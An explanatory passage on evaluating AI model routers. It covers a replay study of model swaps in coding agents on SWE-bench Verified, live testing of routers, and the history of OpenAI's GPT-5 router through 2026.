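An agent writing software may take 50 steps, and each command it runs changes what it sees next. Some routers choose a model at each step. To test them on recorded runs, a researcher must assume that the rest of a run would have gone the same way with a different model. Gonuguntla tested this assumption with about 900 live runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

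The agent used either a small model, Qwen3-4B, or a larger one, Qwen3-14B. Each test went as follows:

1. One model worked on a problem until it finished or reached 50 steps.
2. Gonuguntla went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through the run and rebuilt the software environment by repeating every earlier command.
3. The other model continued from there, with the same message history.
4. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

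The rebuilt environments were almost exact. Of 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as before.

After an early swap, the next command differed from the recording in 74% of runs that moved to the larger model and 77% of runs that moved to the smaller one. In the controls, the figures were 35% and 6%. Any difference in text counted, so some of these changes were probably harmless, but the controls used the same measure. The table shows how much of the rest of the run matched the recording before the first difference.

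| Point of the swap | After a swap | Control, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Small to large, early | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large, late | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small, early | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small, late | 39% | 86% |

The smaller model's output often differed from its recorded output, even though Gonuguntla had set it to always pick the most likely token. Gonuguntla attributes this to the compressed number format in which the server ran the model. On such a server, recorded output doesn't reliably predict what even the same model will produce.

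Gonuguntla then tested whether recorded results predict what happens when a run switches to another model. The prediction was the new model's own recorded result on the same problem. It matched the real result in 97% to 100% of runs, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three real successes and predicted two that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have missed the same three successes but avoided the two false predictions.

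This is good evidence that swapping models sends an agent down a different path. It is weak evidence of how inaccurate router evaluations based on recordings are, because both models were small, their success rates were between 0% and 3%, and five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Gonuguntla does not show that a benchmark based on recordings would rank routers in the wrong order. The results suggest switching to a stronger model early and to a cheaper one late, but Gonuguntla presents both as hypotheses to test with more capable models.

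Weighting the logs does not help much over so many steps. If an old router picked one of two models at random at every step, the chance that it made the same 50 choices as a new router would be about one in a quadrillion. Gonuguntla adds that one model may almost never write the exact commands another would. This second problem applies to logs from a single model, whereas a router that sometimes picks each model at random collects commands from all of them. For that router's logs, only the number of steps remains a problem.

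A service can avoid this problem by choosing one model for the whole task and using the final result as the reward. Replay is then valid again if one task doesn't affect the next, but the service loses any savings from switching models midway.

### Routers in live use

Effects that build up over weeks, such as people leaving a slow service, show up only in a live test. The service would randomly assign some users to the router and others to a fixed model. Assigning users instead of single queries keeps each person's experience consistent and lets the service compare how many come back. Detecting small differences takes many scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting Gemini's 0.009 lead over Mistral, a service would need about 7,700 scored answers in each group if scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

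OpenAI's router for GPT-5 learned from live use on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says the router is "improving over time" through training on users' behavior and measured correctness, but gives no figures for the improvement. The post also does not name the learning algorithm, explain how OpenAI weights the signals, or mention whether the router ever picks a model at random. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture and training methods among the undisclosed details, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a bandit.

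Within days of GPT-5's launch in August 2025, developers reported worse performance, and many critics blamed the router, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder reported that some users found the router's choices opaque and unreliable, and that some suspected it of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money. OpenAI then let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. Manual choices help the user, but they also change which queries the router handles and learns from.

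OpenAI also used the router for safety. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), by October 2025 the router was sending reasoning models the parts of conversations that showed acute distress, and it later sent those parts to an updated version of the fast model. A router trained only on users' ratings would not necessarily learn to do this.

OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users that December "to maximize choice," according to its release notes. The Decoder reported that the feature might return for free users once the technology improved. In March 2026, OpenAI moved the automatic option for paying users into a settings menu. Instant mode could still hand complex requests to a reasoning model until September 14, 2026, according to AI Toolbox's *What Changed Again on October 7, 2026*. OpenAI's current help page confirms that on the Plus and Pro plans, Instant no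 longer moves to a higher thinking level by itself, even if the user asks it to think harder.

OpenAI has not published a controlled comparison of ChatGPT with and without the router, so the router's removal is weak evidence about how well it chose. Besides delay and cost, improvements in the fast models may have contributed to the decision. OpenAI had also planned from the start to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. In GPT-6, a single model, Sol, now covers every level from Instant to Extra High on paid plans. Each level is still a separate arm, but the user chooses it with a slider.
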